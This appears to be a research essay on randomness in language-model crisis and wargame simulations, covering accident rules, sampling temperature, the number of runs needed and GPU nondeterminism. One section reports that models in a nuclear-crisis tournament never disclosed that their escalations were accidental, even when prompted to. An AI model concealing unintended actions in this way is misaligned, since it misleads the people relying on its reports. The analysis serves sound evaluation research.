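Both accidents came on the last turn of games that GPT-5.2 appears to have won, since Payne describes Gemini as annihilated in each. His appendix places the territory calculation before the accident in its list of a turn's steps. If the program follows that order, the accidents didn't affect the final score, and GPT-5.2 would have won with the actions it chose. If the program applies accidents first, they raised GPT-5.2's actions, which widened the gap between the two sides and increased its gain.

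The order could make a large difference in the first-strike game. Strategic threats at 850 and 950 count as only 350 in the territory calculation, unless either side has used nuclear weapons earlier in the game or uses them on the same turn. An action of 1000 always counts in full. If neither side had used nuclear weapons, the accident would have turned an action worth 350 into one worth 1000. The program and the full results are public, so anyone can settle the question by recalculating the last turn.

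These two accidents would matter most for the paper's broader claims if GPT-5.2 would have lost both games without them. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with deadlines. Counting the two games as losses would make its record with deadlines four wins and four losses. Fisher's exact test for the difference between open-ended and deadline games gives a p-value of 0.06 with the reported results and 0.21 with the altered ones.

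GPT-5.2's greater aggression in deadline games doesn't depend on the accidents in the same way. The median of its highest action per game was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. GPT-5.2 played each deadline scenario twice, and Payne gives a range of highest actions for each scenario. If the ends of each range are the highest actions in the two games, replacing the two accidental wars with the actions GPT-5.2 chose lowers the deadline median from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175.

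### Three wins, then three losses

In the tournament's most striking reversal, Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with deadlines. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.10, because two of the 20 ways to distribute three wins over six games are this one-sided. That is the lowest p-value possible with three games of each kind, so the comparison could not have reached the conventional 0.05 threshold.

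The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games were about the loyalty of allies or the rise of a rival power, while the deadline games were about a race for minerals, fear of a first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff. The instructions for the first-strike scenario say that success requires decisive nuclear action, and those for the regime scenario tell the models to consider all options when the alternative is national annihilation. Such wording could increase escalation even without a deadline.

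Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' content. He still thinks the deadlines are the more likely cause, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would test this directly. He also cautions that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to give strong statistical confidence in every finding.

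*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a calmer game with AI players, in which two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war over several turns, although they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of Payne's results and earlier research, so they raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. Their first game is a reason not to generalise from the tournament, but we can't tell from it whether the accident rule caused the difference, because the scenarios differed too.

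### What the models did after an accident

The accidents were more useful for their original purpose. The program told each affected model that its escalation had been unintended and prompted it to consider saying so, but none did. The 46 accidents are not independent, so it is safer to count each of the 18 affected games as one observation. With no disclosures in 18 games, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is 15% of games. Disclosure is therefore rare under these instructions, but it may sometimes happen.

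Payne also found that opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate. He considers this an example of a common human error, explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. This criticism seems too harsh, because Claude's actions in the middle of the ladder exceeded its signals 70% of the time, far more often than accidents alone could explain. An opponent that could not recognise accidents would often have been right to assume that Claude had acted deliberately.

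The main objection in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* is that accidents in Payne's games can only escalate a crisis. This rule is reasonable for Payne's purpose of studying how models handle unintended escalation, but it is a problem when the same games are used to measure how aggressive the models are. If a model always chose 350, with a 10% chance of an accident and all accident sizes equally likely, its average recorded action would be 373. Running more games would not remove this bias. Whether real accidents happen at anything like these rates is a separate question.

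### Recording choices and planning the injects

The simplest improvement is to report the actions a model chose and the actions the program carried out in separate tables, so that readers can distinguish the model's decisions from the crisis that resulted. Payne's program already saves 90 pieces of information per turn, including accidents, so this would probably need no new games. For *Backdoors & Breaches*, the equivalent is a log of every roll and of each card with the turn on which it appeared.

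Assigning injects by a plan also prevents one group of teams from getting harder injects than another by chance. Suppose 18 teams play *Backdoors & Breaches*, nine with an AI assistant and nine without. The organiser can give each of the nine inject cards to one team in each group, on the same turn, and choose at random which team gets which card. Teams within a group then face different injects, but both groups face the same set.

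Accidents in a nuclear crisis are harder to plan, because a model may not take a nuclear-level action on a given turn. The researcher could instead raise each model's first nuclear-level action by one rung in a randomly chosen half of the games. Every model that reaches the nuclear level would then have the same chance of an accident, regardless of how it rated the risk. Comparing the two halves would show how an early accident affects the rest of a crisis. The researcher must not tell the models about the plan, or they might choose a lower first action to compensate.

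### Replaying a game from the event

Even with a plan, each game has its own history before the event. Researchers can remove that difference by running several continuations from the same saved state, some with the event and some without it. They save the whole state of the game just before the event, including the territory, the forces and everything in the models' prompts. Both sets of continuations start from the same position, so earlier play can't explain a difference between them.

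Replaying a game from a point before an accident is much easier with language models than with people. The original players remember the accident, and a new team did not play the earlier turns. A language model can start again from the saved prompt, which contains nothing from the other continuation.

One continuation with the accident and one without would not be enough, since token sampling and later accidents can also change the ending. If the accident raised the probability of war from 30% to 60%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take 42 continuations of each kind, by the formula for comparing two rates. At ten turns each, the 84 continuations would take 840 turns, about two and a half times as many as the whole tournament. Giving both sets the same later accident draws, matched by turn and player, might reduce the number of continuations needed.

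All 84 would still be about one accident in one position. To estimate the effect of accidents in general, it is better to branch from many turns in different games, with fewer continuations from each. The researcher should also insert accidents into turns that had none. If accidents depend on the models' own risk ratings, they occur more often on turns that a model rated as high-risk, and they may have a different effect on other turns.

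The first step for GPT-5.2's two accidental wars requires no language model. The researcher recalculates the last turn with the chosen action, 950 or 725, and checks whether GPT-5.2's lead still reaches 5 points. If it doesn't, the models can play on from there, with one turn left before the deadline in the regime game and ten in the first-strike game.

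## Experiments on sampling temperature and repeated games with language models

Payne built accidents into his tournament, so some of the variation between his games was deliberate. Many crisis simulations with language models have no dice or accident rules, yet their outcomes differ between runs because the models sample their text. Researchers have measured this variation by changing the temperature, rewording the prompts and playing the same game many times.

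### A crisis game without dice

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues designed a game that later experimenters have reused. Eight invented nations, all played by one language model, deal with one another for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation writes up to 250 words of private reasoning and then chooses up to three actions from a list of 27, which range from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. It can send any number of messages. Another model then summarises the consequences, and the summary goes into every nation's prompt the next day.

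After each run, the researchers calculated an escalation score by counting the actions and weighting them by severity. According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the weights range from −2 for de-escalation, such as opening peace talks, to 60 for nuclear escalation.

Rivera and colleagues fixed in advance how each action changes a nation's military strength or wealth. The game therefore has no chance mechanics, and two runs of the same scenario can differ only because of token sampling or nondeterminism.

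The study tested five models, all long superseded, in a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack, with ten runs per condition. All five showed some escalation, which was hard to predict, and in rare cases the simulated nations used nuclear weapons. Four of the models ran at a temperature of 1.0 but Llama-2-Chat ran at 0.5, so any difference between it and the others could come from the temperature instead of the model.

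### The same game at three temperatures

To test how much temperature matters, Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with publicly available weights, running the game ten times at each of three temperatures.

| Temperature | Average escalation score per nation | Change from T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

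The scores also varied less at the lowest temperature, ranging from about 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 12. The averages appear to be daily figures, because the average score on the last day was 11.1 at T = 1 and 6.7 at T = 0.01. The crisis therefore got worse over time even at the lowest temperature, though it stayed milder than at T = 1.

The results section reports the effect as statistically significant (p < 0.05) but doesn't identify the test or what counted as one observation. Ten runs with eight nations produce 80 nation scores per temperature. Treating these scores as independent would overstate the evidence, because nations in the same run react to one another.

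The effect probably remains statistically significant in a stricter analysis that counts each run once. Ten values from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, so if the published ranges describe whole runs, the standard deviations are roughly 3.6 at T = 1 and 1.3 at 0.01. The difference of 3.04 points is then about 2.5 standard errors, with a p-value near 0.03 and a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 5.7 points. The small drop from 3.96 to 3.33 could also easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that temperature affected the score, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

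The paper gives its lowest temperature as 0.0 in the description of the design and 0.01 in the results. At exactly 0, software usually picks the most likely token every time. At 0.01 it still samples, but the draw matters only when two tokens are almost tied. A token whose raw score is 0.1 higher than another's is about 22,000 times as likely, while a gap of 0.01 makes it only 2.7 times as likely.

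Either setting should produce very similar runs, so a range of 1 to 5 is surprising. Near-ties or small differences in the servers' arithmetic may have made the runs diverge. The range may instead describe differences between nations, which have different goals. In that case the ten runs might be nearly identical, and a slightly different prompt could have produced a different history with a different score.

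Changing the instructions had effects similar in size to changing the temperature. At T = 1, telling each nation to write privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average score to 2.76, lower than the average at any temperature tested. A prompt about balancing objectives against risk cut it to 4.61, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support this. As they acknowledge, the game doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its objectives, so a nation that gave up everything it wanted could still get an excellent score. The default setup produced only about six nuclear actions across ten runs, and these may have come from one or two runs, since one strike can provoke another. The de-escalation prompt produced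 none in ten runs, but that result is compatible with nuclear actions occurring in up to 26% of runs.

### How temperature moves an average

In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature changed the average score as well as the spread. The same can happen to escalation scores, because the model chooses its most likely actions more often, and those may score differently from the rest. The effect can be large when a rare action has an extreme score.

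Suppose a nation chooses among three actions, and the model assigns them the probabilities below at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratios between these probabilities.

| Action | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace talks | −2 | 0.70 | 0.861 |
| Military exercise | 4 | 0.28 | 0.138 |
| Nuclear strike | 60 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
| **Average score** | | **0.92** | **−1.13** |

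Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 reduces the standard deviation from 8.9 to 2.6, as expected, but it also changes the average from slightly hostile to peaceful. More than half of that change comes from the nuclear strike, which adds 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 points to the average at T = 1 and only 0.04 at T = 0.5.

A lower temperature can also raise the average. If the three probabilities were 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, halving the temperature would increase the average from 2.76 to 3.06, because the military exercise would become more likely and peace talks less likely. The result for Mistral-7B may therefore not hold for a model whose most probable action is hostile. Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected a small model with little safety training to escalate quickly. That makes their success with prompts more encouraging, but it doesn't show that every model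 would respond to temperature in the same way.

Nuclear strikes account for little of the measured change. Nations averaged 0.08 nuclear actions each over 14 days, which added only about 0.3 points to the daily average of 6.37. More common actions account for more of it, with posturing falling by over 40% and violent escalation by over 80% at the lowest temperature.

A model generates many tokens for each real move, starting with its private reasoning, so the probabilities of whole actions don't follow the simple formula. A lower temperature might make a common argument more likely, for instance that restraint invites attack, and the model would then choose its action based on that argument.

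The temperature may have affected the daily summaries too. Elbaum and Panter made over 1,300 calls to the model at each temperature, but the nations' moves account for only 1,120 of them (8 × 14 × 10). If the remaining calls include the summaries, calmer summaries may have contributed to the lower scores.

Temperature can act as an experimental treatment, much like a change to a nation's instructions. A researcher who compares two models at different temperatures has changed two things at once. Someone who tests a model at temperature 0 when its users will run it at 1 may also underestimate how aggressively it will behave.

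### Free-form advice and reworded prompts

A fixed list of actions makes scoring easy but limits what a model can recommend. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) instead let models answer in their own words. They described a fictional crisis between the United States and China over the Taiwan Strait and asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise the US president.

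They then used BERTScore to measure how much two pieces of advice differed. BERTScore represents each token as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each token to the most similar one in the other text and averages these similarities in both directions. Inconsistency is one minus the score, so identical texts get 0 and unrelated ones get about 1.

The researchers ran 20 simulations per model. In each, the model answered the same prompt 20 times at T = 1, and the researchers averaged the inconsistency over all 190 pairs of answers. Reducing each set of pairs to one number was sensible because every answer appears in 19 pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

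To interpret their inconsistency scores, Shrivastava and colleagues altered answers to general questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance. In the crisis, the answers of all five models differed by far more than synonyms or rearranged sentences could explain. The answers were more consistent when the prompt asked about a specific incident, probably because there were fewer reasonable responses.

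The measure detects differences in content but not in aggression. Shrivastava and colleagues show two GPT-4 answers with an inconsistency score of 0.73, near the top of the range they observed. Both answers recommend diplomacy through the United Nations and stronger defences for the same naval task force. One also recommends withdrawing a damaged destroyer, while the other recommends letting sailors use flares and sound cannons. These differences would matter to a president, but an escalation score might rate the two answers about the same.

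Inconsistency rose steadily with temperature in the four OpenAI models the researchers tested at several settings. Even at 0.2, it stayed above the level they expected for texts with the same meaning. They then set the temperature to 0 and varied the prompt. In one test, they wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning. In another, they built prompts from combinations of five crises, two advisory roles and two choices of country.

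| Change to the prompt at T = 0 | Sampling temperature with similar inconsistency |
|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | About 0.2 (GPT-4 was more consistent than that) |
| Different crisis, role or country | About 0.6 to 0.8 for most models; 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo |

The abstract reports that prompts with equivalent meanings can cause more inconsistency than temperature sampling. For pure rewording, this is true only when compared with sampling at very low temperatures. Every model tested was significantly more consistent across rewordings than across repeated answers to a single prompt at T = 1. Larger changes to the prompt had more effect, but some of that inconsistency could be good judgement, because a different crisis may call for different advice.

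Rewording matters most when researchers choose temperature 0 to make their results stable. At that setting, ten runs of one prompt may give nearly the same answer, even though another wording of the same facts would give a different one. Researchers would then learn more from running ten wordings once each than from running one wording ten times. The same applies to Elbaum and Panter's low-temperature games, which all started from one set of prompts.

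### How many runs a strategic game needs

At ordinary temperatures, a researcher also has to decide how many times to repeat each game. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, using ten open-weight models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Pairs of models played five classic two-player games at a temperature of 1.0, with 300 independent single-round runs (which the paper calls "seeds") per matchup.

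In Chicken, each player dares or swerves, and the worst result comes when both dare. In Stag Hunt, players choose between a safe reward and a larger one that requires cooperation. In Colonel Blotto, players divide a budget among battlefields, and in the Cournot game, firms decide how much to produce. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Mammadli and colleagues define a model's noise as the standard deviation of its scores across runs, divided by its average score. They define signal as the largest gap between any two models' averages, divided by the average for the whole game.

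| Game | Average noise | Range of the models' average scores (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 1.54 | 7.8 to 48.9 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.56 | 56.1 to 77.2 |
| Chicken | 0.36 | 69.6 to 87.5 |
| Vickrey auction | 0.13 | 69.4 to 74.3 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.09 | 48.5 to 50.6 |

Models were easiest to tell apart in Cournot, even though it was by far the noisiest game, because their average scores differed so much. They were hardest to tell apart in Colonel Blotto, the least noisy game, because nearly every model spread its budget evenly. The number of runs needed to compare models therefore depends on how large the noise is relative to the differences between them, and a game with steady results may need more runs than an erratic one.

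The paper's first test of run counts measures how many pairs of models are ranked in the same order by a smaller batch of runs as by the full 300. Reaching 95% agreement took 20 runs in Cournot and 200 in Colonel Blotto. These run counts are probably too low, because the smaller batches come from the same 300 runs they are compared with. The models are so close in Colonel Blotto that even their order after 300 runs may be partly luck.

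The paper also calculates the smallest true difference between two models that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. If both models face the same M opponents and play each one K times, that difference is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / M)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs against the same opponent, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies across opponents. The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier to calculate run counts.

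More runs reduce only the terms divided by K. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, both run-to-run standard deviations are 0.30, ω is 0.10 and there are eight opponents. The smallest detectable difference is 0.166 with ten runs per opponent and 0.105 with 150. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 0.099, while doubling the number of opponents to 16, with 150 runs each, would lower it to 0.074. This explains why the share of detectable differences levelled off at about 150 runs in the study. Some games produced no reliable differences even with 300 runs. In a crisis study that compares two models across several scenarios, the scenarios correspond to the opponents, so beyond some point adding a scenario helps more than running the existing ones again.

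The noise measure doesn't suit escalation scores. It divides by the average, which works when every score is positive, but escalation scores can be negative and may average close to zero. In the three-action example, the noise would be 9.6 at T = 1 and −2.3 at T = 0.5, and a negative amount of noise is meaningless. The standard deviation suits such scores better.

Models can also differ in how much their choices vary at the same temperature. At T = 1, the 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of its rounds of Chicken, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. A researcher who tested only those two might wrongly conclude that random sampling was off.

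Mammadli and colleagues argue that strategic games need far more repetition than ordinary question tests, for which earlier work found about five runs helpful. However, their figures come from single rounds, and they warn that the analysis doesn't carry over to players that learn. They also compare programs that learn which model to use against an opponent, but to save money they ran each matchup only once, for 300 rounds. Each choice depends on earlier rounds, so the 300 rounds form a single learning history and can't show how much results would vary between runs.

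### Twenty games of attack or restraint

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game closer to a crisis. Two copies of the same model choose between attacking and doing nothing for up to ten periods, and any attack ends the game. The highest payoff comes from attacking while the other side does nothing, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Other versions add a third player, a known end date or public messages. Four models each played every version 20 times, for a total of 320 games.

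War broke out in 65% of the basic games, 81.3% of those with three players, all of those with a known end date, and 42.5% of those with messages. In the basic game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, so the opening move nearly always determined whether there was a war.

The basic game also gives unusually direct evidence of the effect of token sampling. In 25 of the 80 games, one copy attacked while the other did nothing. In nearly all of these, the two copies' prompts differed only in the player's name, "Agent A" or "Agent B". The letter might have had some effect, but sampling more likely explains most of these split decisions.

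Chupilkin rightly treats each game as one observation. Across all four models, adding a third player raised the war rate by 16.3 percentage points (standard error 4.7, 95% interval about 7 to 26). The evidence for individual models is much weaker. GPT-5's war rate was already 95%, so it had little room to rise, and its 5-point increase was one extra war in 20 games. Claude Sonnet went from no wars to six, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02. The study supports the claim that a third player makes war more likely for these models as a group, but 20 games each are too few to tell which model reacts most.

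### Five answers to the same nuclear question

Using more prompts with fewer repetitions is better suited to measuring broad tendencies. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy, five times each at a temperature of 1. The questions came from 151 scenarios, 76 of which were about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state either not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

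All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

This disagreement reflects both sampling and the order of the options, which the researchers shuffled for every run. The order probably had little effect, since models chose each of the five positions on escalation questions between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position didn't matter. The experiment can't separate the two causes without some repeated runs that keep the options in the same order.

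The 24% figure also depends on the number of runs. If a model had a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on some question, there would be a 41% chance of at least one nuclear answer in five runs and an 88% chance in 20. More runs would therefore reveal more questions on which a model can give both kinds of answer.

### What crisis studies report

| Study | Repetition | Temperature | How it reports uncertainty |
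|---|---|---|---|
| Shrivastava and colleagues | 20 sets of 20 answers per model | 1.0, with tests from 0.2 to 1.2 | Distribution of scores across sets |
| Elbaum and Panter | 10 games per setting | 0 or 0.01, 0.5 and 1.0 | Significance levels; 95% bands for daily scores |
| Chupilkin | 20 games per model and version | Not stated | 95% intervals for pooled effects |
| Jensen and colleagues | 5 answers per question | 1 | Intervals from resampling scenarios |

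Chupilkin does not report the sampling temperature, which makes the study harder to repeat. Some services no longer let researchers set the temperature, but if the models ran at their default settings, Chupilkin could simply have said so.

Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 responses. To allow for the similarity between answers to the same scenario, they averaged the answers within each scenario, gave every scenario equal weight, and resampled whole scenarios to calculate their intervals. The intervals for escalation therefore depend on 76 scenarios, however many times the models answered each one.

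Dividing the runs among many conditions also reduces precision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) used 90 simulations, with three models in three regions, to study which targets the models would strike. If these were divided evenly, each model had 30 simulations but only ten in each region. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, a large enough gap that 30 simulations each could plausibly establish it. A claim that one model treats one region differently would rest on groups of ten simulations.

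Longer simulations can produce large datasets from few independent runs. Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, simulated a town of 25 residents in two groups for three days. Depending on the condition, they told every resident that the other group threatened their safety and resources, their values and traditions, both or neither. Their main analysis uses 37,105 hourly observations. A town can supply at most 25 × 72 = 1,800, so the data could come from as few as 21 towns, divided among four conditions. The statistical model accounts for repeated observations of the same resident, but residents of the same town also influence each other. The researchers found similar effects in town-wide totals, which are a better check. They also report that the main patterns held across random seeds, which affected both text sampling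 and the assignment of residents to groups.

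## Seeds and repeated identical requests to a language model

Neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees that a language model will give the same answer to the same prompt. A researcher who sends Norland's prompt twice, with the same settings and seed, may get a blockade the first time and an offer to negotiate the second.

### From a rounded sum to a different move

A language model calculates the score of each possible next token by adding up long lists of numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just above 1 are about 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.

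| Order of addition | After the first step | Final total in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 + 0.0027, then + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078 |
| 0.0016 + 1, then + 0.0027 | 1.0016, which rounds down to 1 | 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 |

The more precise 32-bit format, FP32, gives the same total in both orders here, but in other sums the order can still change the last digit.

The order of the additions depends on how the software divides the work among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU). A server usually processes several requests in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can add up a whole list by itself. If it is small, some cores would otherwise be idle, so the software splits each list among several cores and combines their partial sums. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so their requests can change the result of the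 researcher's request. Using a different type or number of GPUs can also change the order.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel processors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quotes their explanation and argues that it is incomplete. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit. The calculations that produce a model's scores generally don't depend on which core finishes first. A server that received the same set of requests would therefore give the same answers, but each user controls only their own request.

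Most rounding differences don't affect the text because one token is clearly ahead, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, while on another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two raw scores had changed by about 0.125, which is one rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32. Greedy decoding then picks a different word, and all the later text can change with it.

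Rounding can also make runs with the same seed differ at higher temperatures. Suppose rounding moves the boundary between negotiation and blockade from 0.665 in one run to 0.655 in another, and the seed produces a draw of 0.66 in both. Norland negotiates in the first run and orders a blockade in the second. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that runs with a fixed seed often produce different outputs.

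The longer a game runs, the more likely these small differences are to change its text. In the game by Rivera and colleagues, the nations' private reasoning alone could run to 28,000 words. If each token had one chance in 10,000 of changing, a text of 1,000 tokens would come out the same 90% of the time, but a game of 28,000 tokens only 6% of the time.

### How much repeated requests differ

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The other differences arose later in the texts.

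That experiment shows how often the wording changes, but not whether the changes matter. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). One of their tests was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations.

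| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (percentage points) | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 119 |

According to the abstract, the largest effects were up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in output length. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been larger. The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so an early change can affect more text.

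A standard deviation of 9.2 points is about what coin tosses would produce over 30 answers (√(0.25/30), or 9.1 points). Twelve configurations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but for this model, changing the hardware and batch size seems to have had as much effect as new random draws would. A crisis game in which models reason at length before each move could be just as sensitive.

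Larger tests hide much of this variation. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.0 point, although over 90% of its answers diverged at some point in the text, compared with 2.2% in FP32. A study can therefore report a reproducible average even when the individual answers are not reproducible, but that average does not explain why a single simulated crisis ended in war.

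Under ordinary sampling, a model's individual answers can also vary between runs while its overall accuracy barely changes. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 79% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, but on only 50% at 1.0. The standard deviation of its overall accuracy never exceeded 0.4 percentage points. The three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were much more consistent, giving stable answers to 87% to 99% of the questions.

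Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked directly at the probabilities behind the text. They ran models on a single GPU alongside randomly chosen other requests, 50 times per setting, and recorded how much each token's probability varied. About 90% of the probabilities they examined varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was substantial for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. (The abstract gives the wider range of 0.1 to 0.9.)

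The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. With two possible tokens, if rounding changes the gap between their scores by a small amount d, a token's probability p changes by about

p(1 − p) × d

For d = 0.1, the probability changes by 2.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 0.1 points at p = 0.99. Rounding can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, but it barely affects the probability of a token that the model almost never picks. A rare action can still become more likely if rounding changes an earlier close choice, and that choice changes the reasoning that leads to the action.

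Fu and colleagues found similar variation across models, GPU types and model sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They suggest that researchers could estimate a model's sensitivity from one run by counting the tokens that were close choices. They found more variation with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found more with smaller ones, so it is too early to recommend a particular batch size as safer.

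Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and they warn that BF16 may require substantially more runs for the same statistical confidence, though their results support a narrower conclusion about runs that reuse seeds. In FP32, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME was the same in all six configurations they compared, which suggests that they reused the same seeds. In BF16, the standard deviation of the average score across configurations was 0.7 points with 16 runs per question and 0.2 with 64. Rounding had apparently changed the text each seed produced, so each configuration amounted to a new set of draws. A researcher who uses a new seed for every run gets new draws anyway, so rounding should add little to the variance.

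### Making the result independent of the batch

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed adding the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. The software gives up some of the shortcuts that make small or unusual batches fast. For example, when adding up results for 1,000 earlier tokens, it might normally divide them into as many equal parts as needed to keep the cores busy. The batch-invariant version always uses parts of 256, with a smaller one of 232 at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

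The batch-invariant software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Developers soon built the method into SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs that researchers use to run models on their own machines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, which makes sampling above temperature zero repeatable.

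In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described the feature as in beta and off by default. Its examples combine a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. The feature now works on a range of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. vLLM previously supported it only on NVIDIA's newer H- and B-series.

Turning the feature on doesn't guarantee identical results for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores that two models produced for the same prompts in different batches.

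| Software and mode | Identical results for Llama 3.1 8B (of 296) | Identical results for Gemma 3 4B (of 296) |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, standard | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |

These figures are for the FlashAttention 3 attention software. With a different choice, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched 242 of the Gemma results. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so researchers should check the list before relying on this mode. The test was also stricter than comparing texts, because a tiny difference in scores often doesn't change the chosen token.

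Another of their tests is relevant to replaying a game from a saved turn. During the original game, the model generates its text one token at a time, but when the researcher restarts from a saved prompt, the software processes that text all at once. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, the two methods gave identical scores for Llama in all 384 comparisons, but for Gemma, with the same attention software, in only 5. A game continued from a saved turn may therefore differ from the original even if nothing in the game has changed.

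The loss of speed is still the main obstacle to deterministic answers, and a strong reason for a commercial service not to offer them. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant calculations can reduce a server's output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed a deterministic answer was added to a batch of ten ordinary requests. The output of the whole batch fell by 56%, because all the requests had to use the slower calculations.

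The slowdown from deterministic modes may be shrinking. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured existing deterministic modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times the standard time per token, while their method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as standard. It keeps many of the fast calculations and holds constant only the values that would otherwise make the software switch calculations from one batch to another.

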